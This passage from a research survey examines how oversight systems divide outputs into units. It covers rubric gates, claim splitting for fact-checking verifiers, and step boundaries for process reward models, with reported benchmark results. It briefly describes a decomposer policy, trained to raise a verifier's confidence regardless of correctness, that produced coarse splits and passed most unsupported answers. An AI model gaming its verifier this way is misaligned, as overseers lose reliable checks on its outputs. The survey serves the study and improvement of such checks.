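Giving more important units more weight may still not lower the overall score enough when one of them fails. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, gives 0.08% of the total weight to the file extension and 10.36% to the accuracy of the final calculation. A spreadsheet that fails only on the final calculation still scores almost 90%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a measure of this problem called *failure score retention*, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion.

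A *gate* is a stronger remedy because failing an essential unit overrides the rest of the score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Otherwise it receives the usual weighted sum. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional projects, gives its fatal criteria no weight and checks them separately. It also applies rules for criteria that depend on one another before adding up the points.

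*From Structure to Validity* (2026) offers some evidence that the aggregation rule matters less than this suggests. When the criteria and the verdicts on them were held fixed, neither changing the weights nor arranging the criteria in a hierarchy consistently improved the results. But the experiment compared ways of weighting and grouping scores, so it is weak evidence about gates.

Suppose one unit in the ten-unit example is essential, and a text passes if the verifier accepts that unit and the mean is at least 0.8. A wholly true text then passes 94% of the time, a text with a false minor unit 90%, and a text with a false essential unit 5%. This gate catches most serious errors and rejects 6% of wholly true texts, compared with 40% under the all-must-pass rule. However, someone has to identify the essential unit in advance, and the verdict depends heavily on whether the verifier judges that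 unit correctly.

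## Whether splitting makes fact-checking more accurate

Splitting can raise or lower a verifier's accuracy. A short claim is easier to judge than a long passage, but every extra claim needs evidence and gives the decomposer another chance to make a mistake.

### Split and unsplit checking compared

Hu and colleagues compared split and unsplit checking on four sets of human-labelled texts: 382 Wikipedia claims from the WiCE dataset, 400 political claims from ClaimDecomp, 184 ChatGPT answers from FELM, and 396 much longer answers from Bing Chat. GPT-4o mini split the texts using the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The verifiers were AlignScore, GPT-4o mini, and MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check claims against documents. When a text was not split, the whole text was both the search query and the claim to judge.

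The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts that the system accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | WiCE's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
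| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Bing Chat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Bing Chat | GPT-4o mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

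Splitting raised balanced accuracy in 17 of the 33 comparisons. It did so in 11 of 12 with AlignScore, the weakest verifier, but in only 3 of 12 with MiniCheck and 3 of 9 with GPT-4o mini.

AlignScore's gains from splitting matter little in practice. FActScore's split raised its score on WiCE from 54.8% to 56.9%, while MiniCheck's lowest score on the same claims was 71.1%. An overseer would gain far more from a better verifier than from splitting. The gain also depended on which model did the splitting. When Llama 3.1 8B ran the same FActScore prompt, AlignScore scored 52.4%, lower than without splitting.

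Splitting the Bing Chat answers greatly changed the kind of mistakes the verifiers made, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. Without splitting, GPT-4o mini accepted 84% of the supported answers and MiniCheck accepted 23%. After FActScore's prompt split each answer into about 58 units, GPT-4o mini accepted 17% and MiniCheck 87%. Each verifier's acceptance rate for unsupported answers moved in the same direction as its rate for supported ones, so its balanced accuracy stayed close to guessing.

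MiniCheck's shift may have occurred because it compared a claim with one search result at a time and kept the best score. A single search result will rarely support everything in a long answer, but it may well support one small claim. GPT-4o mini's shift probably came from using the harmonic mean to combine the unit scores. With 58 units, one score below about 0.017 is enough to reject an answer even if all the others are perfect.

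### Four kinds of decomposition error

Hu and colleagues then read cases in which the verifier had judged the text correctly as a whole but wrongly after it was split. They sorted the decomposers' mistakes into four kinds.

| Error | Original text | Result of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | France cancelled Pakistanis' visas and deported others because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron | Claims about the visas and deportations, with no cause |
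| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 | A claim about "the bacterium", without saying which one |
| Over-decomposition | An answer about the Su-57 aircraft that opens with a disclaimer | Separate claims for each part of the disclaimer, including "I am an AI language model" |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and Jose Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund | Four claims that they did not found these institutions |

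In the last example, the original text is false but all four units are true. A perfect verifier would therefore pass the text, because the decomposer corrected the error instead of preserving it.

Hu and colleagues examined two decomposers and found that FActScore's prompt over-decomposed much more often, while VeriScore's was more likely to leave out context. GPT-4o classified the errors, and human reviewers agreed with it on 83% of a sample of 100 splits.

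Hu and colleagues used the categories to repair splits. They gave a model the definitions and had it criticise and rewrite each split before GPT-4o mini verified the units. On FELM, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's split from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers, though its F1 score of 70.6 remained slightly below the unsplit 71.6. They tested the repair with two decomposers on three datasets, and in all six combinations the repaired splits had higher balanced accuracy than unsplit checking, by 0.1 to 3.0 points.

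Those margins are small for datasets of this size, since three points on FELM is five or six answers. The rewriting prompt also let the model leave a text unsplit if it was already clear and concise, so some of the improvement may have come from splitting less.

### Easier questions and added noise

Hu and colleagues explain their mixed results as a trade-off. Let *A(k)* be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, where *k*<sub>*o*</sub> is the complexity of the original text and *k*<sub>*d*</sub> the average complexity of its units. Let *e*<sub>*r*</sub> be the chance that a bad search spoils the verdict on the unsplit text. After splitting, *E*<sub>*r*</sub> is the accumulated search error and *E*<sub>*d*</sub> the error from decomposition. The change in accuracy is:

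$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Suppose bad searches make 5% of verdicts on whole texts wrong, and errors in searching and splitting together make 15% of verdicts on split texts wrong. If a weak verifier's accuracy on the remaining verdicts rises from 60% for whole texts to 80% for small claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. A strong verifier has less room to improve. If its accuracy on the remaining verdicts rises from 90% to 95%, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 86% to 81%.

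The formula is more useful as a description than as a prediction. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of noise separately, and the formula has no term for how verdicts on single units are combined. Under the all-must-pass rule, for example, a verifier's accuracy on single units differs from its accuracy on the whole text.

In an earlier experiment, *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested splitting without search by giving each verifier a claim together with the document to check it against. It then used WiCE's prompt to split the claims into two to four facts each, and accepted a claim only if every fact passed. The benchmark combines ten human-labelled datasets, one of which already consisted of atomic facts and so needed no splitting.

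| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, unsplit | Balanced accuracy, split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 58.8 |

These verifiers are now old, but their results complicate the idea that splitting helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. SummaC-CV, the weakest in the table, lost the most from splitting. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, although splitting nearly doubled the cost of running it on the benchmark, from $107 to $212.

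MiniCheck's training may explain why splitting did not help it. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim depended on a pair of sentences. They then removed one of those sentences to make a second version of the document, so that one fact, and therefore the whole claim, usually lost its support. To label both versions correctly, a model has to detect a single unsupported fact inside a longer sentence. A model that has learned to do this gains little from splitting, but it still has more chances to make a mistake, and under the all-must-pass rule, wrongly rejecting one fact means rejecting the whole claim.

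Tang and colleagues add that splitting may still be needed to find evidence, even if it is not needed to judge a claim against evidence already found.

### Whether each unit has its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that earlier results conflict partly because systems supply evidence in different ways. One system finds separate evidence for each unit, while another gives every unit the same evidence, gathered for the whole claim.

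The researchers tested both arrangements on 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking-news events. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 units, which the researchers checked by hand. Three doctoral students then read news articles from around the time of each event, labelled every unit true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label. Finally, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged whether each rumour as a whole was true or false.

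Given the unsplit rumour and all its evidence, the model had a macro-F1 score of 0.564. (Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on true and on false rumours.) With split rumours, the score depended on both the evidence and the labels that came with the units:

| Labels supplied with the units | Same evidence repeated | Each unit's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
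| Labels predicted by Qwen3 | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Labels predicted by a graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

The best result, 0.627, is a clear improvement on unsplit checking, but the model was given labels with the correct verdict on every unit. Without labels, giving each unit its own evidence scored slightly worse than not splitting. Separate evidence mattered most when a model had produced the labels and some were wrong, perhaps because the final judge could compare a doubtful label with the few sentences relevant to it. When the same evidence was repeated for every unit, the judge had to find those sentences again each time.

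The rows with predicted labels appear to come from a smaller held-out set, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. Human annotators also supplied all the separate evidence. An automated system would have to find that evidence itself, and would sometimes pick the wrong sentences.

Akhter and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets, which had no labels or separate evidence for individual units. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting with repeated evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which was not a statistically significant difference. The effect of splitting with repeated evidence ranged from slightly helpful on the rumours to clearly harmful on MMM-Fact.

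### Abstaining and guessing

A verifier that cannot determine whether a unit is true can guess or abstain. Suppose a rumour has five true units and the evidence on one of them is thin. If the verifier guesses "false", the aggregator may reject the whole rumour because of that one verdict. If the verifier answers "unverified", the other four verdicts still count and the overseer knows which unit needs more evidence.

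Akhter and colleagues used two models to predict labels. The graph neural network labelled 35% of units "unverified", while Qwen3 labelled 16% that way. Qwen3 performed much better on single units, with a macro-F1 of 56.9% against 45.8%. Yet when each unit had its own evidence, Qwen3's labels led to only slightly better verdicts on whole rumours (0.596 against 0.584). Qwen3 gave more "false" verdicts, and 72% of them were wrong.

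Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining limits the damage from a verifier's mistakes. This is plausible, but their experiment does not establish it. The model that abstained more did not produce better final verdicts, and its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.12). It also identified only 4% of the false units, compared with 31% for Qwen3, so abstaining let many errors through.

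Abstaining also helps only if the aggregation rule treats "unverified" differently from "false". VeriScore's rule treats them the same, so abstaining on a true claim lowers the writer's score as much as wrongly rejecting it. Akhter and colleagues used a language model as the aggregator, which could weight the two labels differently.

### Faithful splits and wrong verdicts

Some recent decomposers make few mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses and judged 409 of them (99.8%) faithful to the response. Thirteen claims were accurate but unclear without their context, and the model missed 3 claims. Together with the one unfaithful claim, that makes 17 problems in 15 responses, so a very low error rate per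 claim can still mean about one problem per response.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, measured how much such problems affect the final score. Their system checks answers to veterinary questions against the passages those answers cite, and gives more weight to claims that could harm an animal if wrong. In a random sample of 120 text segments, most about a sentence long, they found 11 flawed splits. Five slightly changed the meaning, three did not split far enough, two left a reference unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims.

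Correcting the 11 splits by hand and rerunning the rest of the system changed the scores of those segments by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change across all 120 segments was 0.006, which matters little for comparing systems, but a change of 0.07 could still decide the verdict on a segment close to a pass mark.

These results suggest that decomposition adds less noise than it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments, at least for these kinds of text. But even when a unit accurately repeats what the output says, the verifier still has to find the right evidence and read it correctly. Akhter and colleagues used the same hand-checked units throughout their rumour experiments, yet the scores for split rumours ranged from 0.434 to 0.627 as the evidence and labels changed. The measures in DecMetrics would not reflect this variation, because they compare units only with the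 original text and with one another.

A faithful unit can also be the wrong size for the method that checks it. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that turns each claim into a question, asks a model that question several times, and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of error. It has trouble with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model could give a different correct answer each time. The original sentence lists all her professions, so a question about them has one complete answer. In most of their tests, this method did better on sentences than on claims, even though sentences were generally harder to judge.

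### Training a decomposer for its verifier

Prompts such as FActScore's produce the same kind of split for every verifier. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to split text in a way that suits the verifier MiniCheck. For each sentence, the model finds the verifiable content, adds missing context, identifies relations such as cause or comparison, and then writes the claims. It first learned from about 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model.

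Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward made of three parts. One part is for correct formatting. Another comes from a language model that checks each claim against a list of requirements, such as including every necessary qualifier. The third depends on MiniCheck's verdicts. If the geometric mean of its probabilities for the claims is *p*, and the human label *ℓ* is 1 for a supported text and 0 for an unsupported one, this part of the reward is:

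$$r = 1 - (p - \ell)^2$$

A probability of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99 if the text is supported but only 0.19 if it is not. By contrast, the policy that Lu and colleagues trained was rewarded for raising the verifier's confidence whether or not the verdict was right. However, training with this accuracy-based reward requires human labels.

Across six test settings, the trained decomposer averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8%. VeriScore's prompt scored 69.8%, the policy from Lu and colleagues 65.9%, and FActScore's prompt 65.5%. The same four-step prompt scored 69.2% without training and 71.1% with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so training a small decomposer raised the score slightly more than using a very large one.

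These figures show that some splits are better than others, but the main comparison doesn't include unsplit text. Hu and colleagues provide a rough substitute, since they used MiniCheck on two of the same datasets in a similar setup. With unsplit text, they got a balanced accuracy of 56.8% on FELM and 52.2% on Bing Chat, compared with 56.4% and 55.5% for the trained decomposer. Even a decomposer trained for its verifier may therefore do no better than leaving shorter answers whole.

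The checklist was important to the training. When Magomere and colleagues started from the untrained model and rewarded only formatting and MiniCheck's verdicts, the model learned to make fewer, larger units. Macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in the training data, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM. The full method largely avoided this loss, but its 67.2% on FELM was still below the untrained prompt's score.

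Very coarse splits can also hide a failure to catch errors. On Bing Chat, the policy from Lu and colleagues averaged fewer than two units per answer. It accepted 94% of supported answers but rejected only 8% of unsupported ones.

### Tests with newer verifiers

The verifiers in the controlled comparisons above are mostly small or several years old. Kartáč and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model scored the veterinary segments both claim by claim and with a single overall score from 0 to 1. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings matched a ranking based on expert ratings, measured by Spearman correlation.

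| Verifier | Claim by claim | Single overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The gap is large, but the design of the comparison favours splitting. The experts rated each claim for support and potential harm rather than scoring whole segments, and the same formula combined their ratings and the models' ratings. The formula weights a claim with the highest harm rating about 50 times as heavily as one with the lowest, and a model would struggle to reproduce that weighting in a single overall score.

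However, the weighting cannot explain the whole gap, because the correlations were about as high as before when Kartáč and colleagues kept the split but ignored potential harm. Recent models therefore do seem to need the split to estimate how much of a passage its sources support. Finding out whether they also need it to decide if a passage is acceptable would require experts to judge whole passages.

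Bouchard and colleagues found a similar advantage in a different task, estimating how factual a response is by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. On biographies, the best claim-level method had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 with factual accuracy, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 for the best method that compared whole responses. The advantage was less consistent on questions about science and geography, where a whole-response method did best for GPT-4o mini. The study again measured accuracy using grades for the individual units.

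### When splitting helps

Text length makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues built passages from one to nine single-sentence claims taken from Bing Chat answers, and GPT-4o split each passage into a fixed number of units. The table gives the F1 scores for four of the lengths.

| Sentences in the passage | Unsplit | 2 units | 3 units | 6 units | 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
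| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only lowered the score. A moderate split raised the score for longer passages, but splitting six- and nine-sentence passages into nine units removed the whole gain. Hu and colleagues suggest using fewer units than there are sentences, which is much coarser than FActScore's usual several units per sentence.

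They also lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that came before them on Wikipedia. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on unsplit text fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting then improved it by up to one point. This evidence is weaker because the labels still applied only to the original claims, so an added sentence could be unsupported without changing the label.

Splitting is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when a text makes several separate assertions, no single source covers them all, and the system can find good evidence for each. It is least likely to help when the verifier already has a short claim and the document that settles it. An overseer can test whether splitting helps a particular system by running it on a sample of labelled texts with and without splitting, as long as the test counts wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections.

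Tang and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy, but they still suggest splitting as a way to locate errors.

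## Dividing reasoning into steps for process supervision

A process reward model (PRM) scores reasoning step by step. Unlike factual claims, steps build on earlier steps, so one mistake can invalidate everything after it. How the reasoning is divided therefore affects where an overseer finds the first mistake and how much of the remaining reasoning counts as wrong.

### What a PRM scores

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a PRM as a function that takes a solution *y* and returns a list of pieces, each with a score:

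$$f(y) = \big((s_1, r_1), (s_2, r_2), \ldots, (s_n, r_n)\big)$$

The pieces *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, placed end to end, make up the whole solution. An *outcome reward model*, which gives a solution a single score, fits the same definition with *n* = 1, so the two kinds of model formally differ only in how they cut the solution. Two systems with the same scoring network but different cuts are therefore different PRMs.

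A PRM normally scores a step using the question and all the reasoning up to the end of that step. The step therefore keeps its earlier context, unlike a claim that a decomposer has extracted from a text. Moving a boundary changes how much of the reasoning each score is based on. If the boundary falls in the middle of a calculation, the model has to score unfinished work.

Some artificial tasks have natural steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles about restaurant prices and tells the model to work out the price of one new dish in each step. But for its logic puzzles, the instructions ask for "atomic" steps without defining them.

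*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the field has no principled way to decide where a reasoning step begins and ends. It uses computer code as an example. Scoring every line splits structures that only make sense as a whole, while scoring every function produces very few scores. A process reward model may even give valid code a low score because it was split at an awkward point.

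### Ways to cut

| Method | Where a step ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | At a new line or a blank line | Layout may not follow the reasoning |
| "Step" labels | Before "Step 2:", "Step 3:" and so on | The model has to write the labels reliably |
| Fixed token budget | After a set amount of text | The cut can fall in the middle of a deduction |
| Trigger words | At words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" | It misses a change of direction in other words |
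| Entropy or confidence | Where the model is unsure what to write next | The model may be unsure only about wording |
| Learned boundaries | Where a trained model marks the end of a step | The model copies the habits of its training examples |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

Simple rules are more common than the alternatives, according to *PDCR* (2026), because they take little compute and work with any model. Explicit labels usually require extra training, and Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) say in *PRPO* that such labels generalize poorly to models without that training.

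Ding and colleagues cut by *entropy* instead, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the model gives token *i* a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the entropy is:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many continuations seem equally likely. Their method cuts at the five tokens with the highest entropy, dropping any within ten tokens of an earlier cut. Other researchers had found that such peaks often occur at words like "wait" and "however", so cutting by entropy and cutting at trigger words will often give similar steps. AdaptiveStep, one of the surveyed systems, also uses the model's confidence to place its boundaries.

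The way a solution is split into steps can even depend on other solutions. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to a question and rewards each one by comparing it with the rest. It normally uses only outcome scores, but Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, it is equivalent to training with a hidden process reward model (PRM). The hidden steps end where the sampled answers diverge, so the same answer can be split differently when it is sampled with different answers. If three answers begin with the same words and two of them are correct, the shared opening is a step with a score of 2/3.

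### One solution under two cuts

Suppose five friends buy tickets at 12 dollars each and get 10% off the total. The table shows a model's solution divided in two ways.

| Sentence | Cut after every sentence | Cut at "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60 dollars. | Step 1 | Step 1 (first error) |
| The discount is 10% of 60, which is 5 dollars. | Step 2 (first error) | Step 1 (first error) |
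| They pay 60 − 5 = 55 dollars. | Step 3 | Step 1 (first error) |
| Wait, 90% of 60 is 54. | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| So they pay 54 dollars. | Step 5 | Step 2 |

The discount is wrong and should be 6 dollars. Splitting by sentence puts this first error in step 2 and leaves the correct multiplication in a separate step labeled good. Splitting at "Wait" puts the error in step 1 along with the multiplication, so both are labeled bad. Training a model on labels from the second split discourages a correct calculation.

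How a solution is split into steps also changes how hard it is to find the error. In ProcessBench, a common test for PRMs, a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the PRM's answer. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

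Suppose a PRM places the ticket error in the third sentence instead of the second. Its answer is wrong if each sentence is a step, but right if the text is split at "Wait", because both sentences are then in step 1. Having fewer steps also makes random guessing more accurate. A random choice among the steps and "no error" is right one time in six with the five sentence steps, and one time in three with the two steps split at "Wait". Error-detection scores are therefore comparable only if every model receives the same steps.

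### Labels after the first error

The third sentence of the ticket solution subtracts correctly but uses the wrong discount. An annotator could call it right, because it follows from the previous sentence, or wrong, because the friends do not pay 55 dollars. For this reason, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined" and labels *prefixes* instead. A prefix is everything from the start of the solution to the end of a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels can change only once, from good to bad, and the annotator only has to find the first error.

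Lightman and colleagues used the steps of an incorrect solution only up to its first error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reaches a similar result but keeps all the steps. Its model's scores drop at the first error and stay low afterwards, which the paper treats as a strength.

This convention suits short solutions from models that rarely notice their own mistakes. Newer reasoning models often correct themselves, as in the last two sentences of the ticket solution. Those sentences are true and lead to the right answer, but under a first-error rule they count as wrong.

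Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three existing PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer. Some solutions had no errors, while others contained a mistake that the model later corrected. Accuracy at recognizing correct solutions fell from 98% on the first group to 88% on the second for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM, and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd. Part of this drop reflects a difference in definitions, because first-error labels train a PRM to reject any solution containing an error, even if the final answer is right.

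Yang and colleagues replace the convention with two rules:

- *Error propagation*: a step that builds on an earlier mistake, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is wrong.
- *Error cessation*: a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is right.

If each sentence is a step, the second and third sentences of the ticket solution are labeled wrong under these rules, and the last two are labeled right. But the labels also depend on how the solution is split. Suppose the third and fourth sentences form one step, "They pay 60 − 5 = 55 dollars. Wait, 90% of 60 is 54." That step corrects the mistake, so under the second rule all of it is labeled right, including the false statement that they pay 55 dollars.

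Yang and colleagues give an even harder example from a real solution to a geometry problem. A point C lies on a 120-degree arc between A and B. The model writes that angle ACB is 60 degrees, then that it is "not necessarily 60 degrees", and then again that it is 60 degrees. The angle is actually 120 degrees, half of the 240-degree arc it faces. The doubt was justified, and the statements before and after it were wrong. Starting a new step at "Wait" puts the justified doubt in the same step as the return to the wrong answer, so neither label, correct or incorrect, describes the whole step.

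Labels made by continuing a solution from each step have a related problem. A model that continues from the false discount may correct the mistake and still reach 54 dollars, which makes the false step look correct. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and less often on solutions with more steps.

### Re-dividing long solutions

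Yang and colleagues also changed the cut. They found that blank lines broke up connected reasoning and produced too many steps to label economically. Their replacement has three stages:

1. A program replaces every line break with a space, which removes the original layout.
2. A language model divides the text again. It joins closely related steps, separates distinct pieces of reasoning, and limits the number and length of the steps.
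3. The researchers train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,000 of these solutions, so that it marks boundaries as it writes.

The resulting steps are long. Solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, averaged 5,376 tokens and 13.1 steps, or about 410 tokens per step. Steps in solutions to the harder AIME 2024 problems averaged about 500 tokens. A step of that length can contain several deductions, as well as a mistake and its correction.

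OpenAI's o1 then labelled the steps using the two rules, and the researchers trained a PRM on the labels. When this PRM chose the best of 64 solutions on MATH500, it was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other PRMs. It also had the highest F1 score for labelling individual steps, 0.83 against 0.77. It had an advantage on the step test, however, because o1 and human annotators labelled that test using the same rules.

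A further experiment tested whether labels after the first error help by training another PRM on the same solutions cut off at their first mistake. Given 64 candidate solutions per MATH500 problem, that PRM chose a correct one 78.0% of the time, against 79.2% for a comparable PRM trained on all the steps. But the difference disappeared when the researchers added more truncated solutions to equalize the number of labels. On MATH500, at least, later steps seem to help mainly by providing more labels per solution. The AIME 2024 results favour the full labels, but only by one or two problems out of 30.

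### How the cut affects error detection and answer selection

*ToolPRM* (2025) reports a benefit from finer steps in function calling, where a model writes structured commands to operate other software. Single-step accuracy can't be compared fairly between PRMs that use different steps, so the paper also measured how well each PRM judged a complete sequence of calls. The PRMs with finer steps did better on both measures. Function calls have a fixed syntax with clear places to divide them, so the result may not carry over to ordinary prose.

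In selecting answers to mathematics problems, the choice of process reward model (PRM) mattered much more than how the solutions were divided. Yang and colleagues gave four PRMs ten candidate solutions, at most two of them correct, for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They divided the solutions, which a different model had written, either at reflection words or at blank lines.

| PRM | Problems right, cut at reflection words | Problems right, cut at blank lines |
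|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 16 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 11 | 10 |
| Skywork-PRM | 9 | 9 |
| Math-Shepherd | 8 | 9 |

No PRM's result changed by more than one problem, probably because Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step. The PRM computes that score from the whole solution, wherever the earlier boundaries fall, so it works much like an outcome reward model. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score would give the step boundaries more influence, because it uses every step's score.

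The division into steps is only one aspect of a solution's form. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found in *EST-PRM* that some PRMs' scores change when a solution's form changes but its correctness does not.

### How the cut affects training

The largest reported effect of how reasoning is split into steps comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen mathematics model with a mixture of outcome and step rewards. They varied the split while keeping the process reward model (PRM) and the training method the same.

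| Training method | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only (GRPO) | 61.2% |
| Step rewards, cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| Step rewards, pieces of equal length | 29.8% |
| Step rewards, cuts at random points | 2.4% |

The untrained model scored 49.8% with four worked examples in its prompt, so training with the two poor cuts destroyed abilities the model already had. The gain from the good cut was modest by comparison, at 16 problems out of 500.

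Ding and colleagues suggest that a badly placed cut mixes correct and incorrect reasoning in one piece. Every token in a piece gets the same step score, so a high score reinforces the errors and a low score discourages the correct parts. This probably contributes, but the entropy method must produce mixed pieces too. It splits any solution into at most six pieces, so a solution with twelve real steps cannot have a piece for each. The explanation also doesn't account for why random cuts should be so much worse than equal ones.

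Another possible cause is that the PRM had learned from complete steps and scored fragments unreliably. The training method was also unstable. Even with entropy cuts, one change to the normalization of step scores made accuracy fall to almost zero after several rounds of training. Random cuts may have triggered this instability, in which case a more stable method would show a smaller difference between cuts.

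Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found smaller effects with fixed token budgets. Their aim was to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. They have no separate PRM. Instead, they measure how much each step raises the model's own confidence in the correct answer. If *ℓ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step *k*, and *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> is its value before any reasoning, the step earns:

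$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

A step gets credit only if it raises confidence above every earlier level. These gains add up to the highest confidence reached minus the starting confidence, so how the text is split has little effect on the total and mainly affects which text gets the credit. If one sentence in a 600-token passage produces the whole gain, splitting the passage into 150-token steps gives all the credit to the step containing that sentence, while treating the passage as a single step spreads the credit across all 600 tokens.

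When an answer is too long, the method adds a penalty that falls most heavily on the steps with the smallest gains. Li and colleagues tried step budgets of 150, 350 and 650 tokens, extending each step to the next line break. On MATH500, accuracy was 83.6% with 150-token steps and 86.5% with 350-token steps, though the shorter steps produced shorter answers (1,353 tokens against 1,597). On AIME 2024, raising the budget from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 33.9% to 29.0% and lengthened answers from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens. They conclude that very short steps lead to excessive penalties, while very long ones make it hard to tell which parts are useful.

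The best budget of 350 tokens per step is close to the average step length in Yang and colleagues' solutions, but this may be a coincidence, since the two systems score steps differently. Steps can also exceed this budget because Li and colleagues allow at most 25 per answer, so a 12,000-token answer has steps of about 480 tokens.

### Whether errors in counting steps cancel out

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, also train models to reason more briefly, but they count steps instead of scoring them. A new step begins at each trigger word, so the number of steps *k* is one more than the number of trigger words. If *μ* is the average number of steps among the correct answers in a group, a correct answer receives:

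$$R = \alpha\left[1 - \beta \tanh\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\mu}\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{form}}$$

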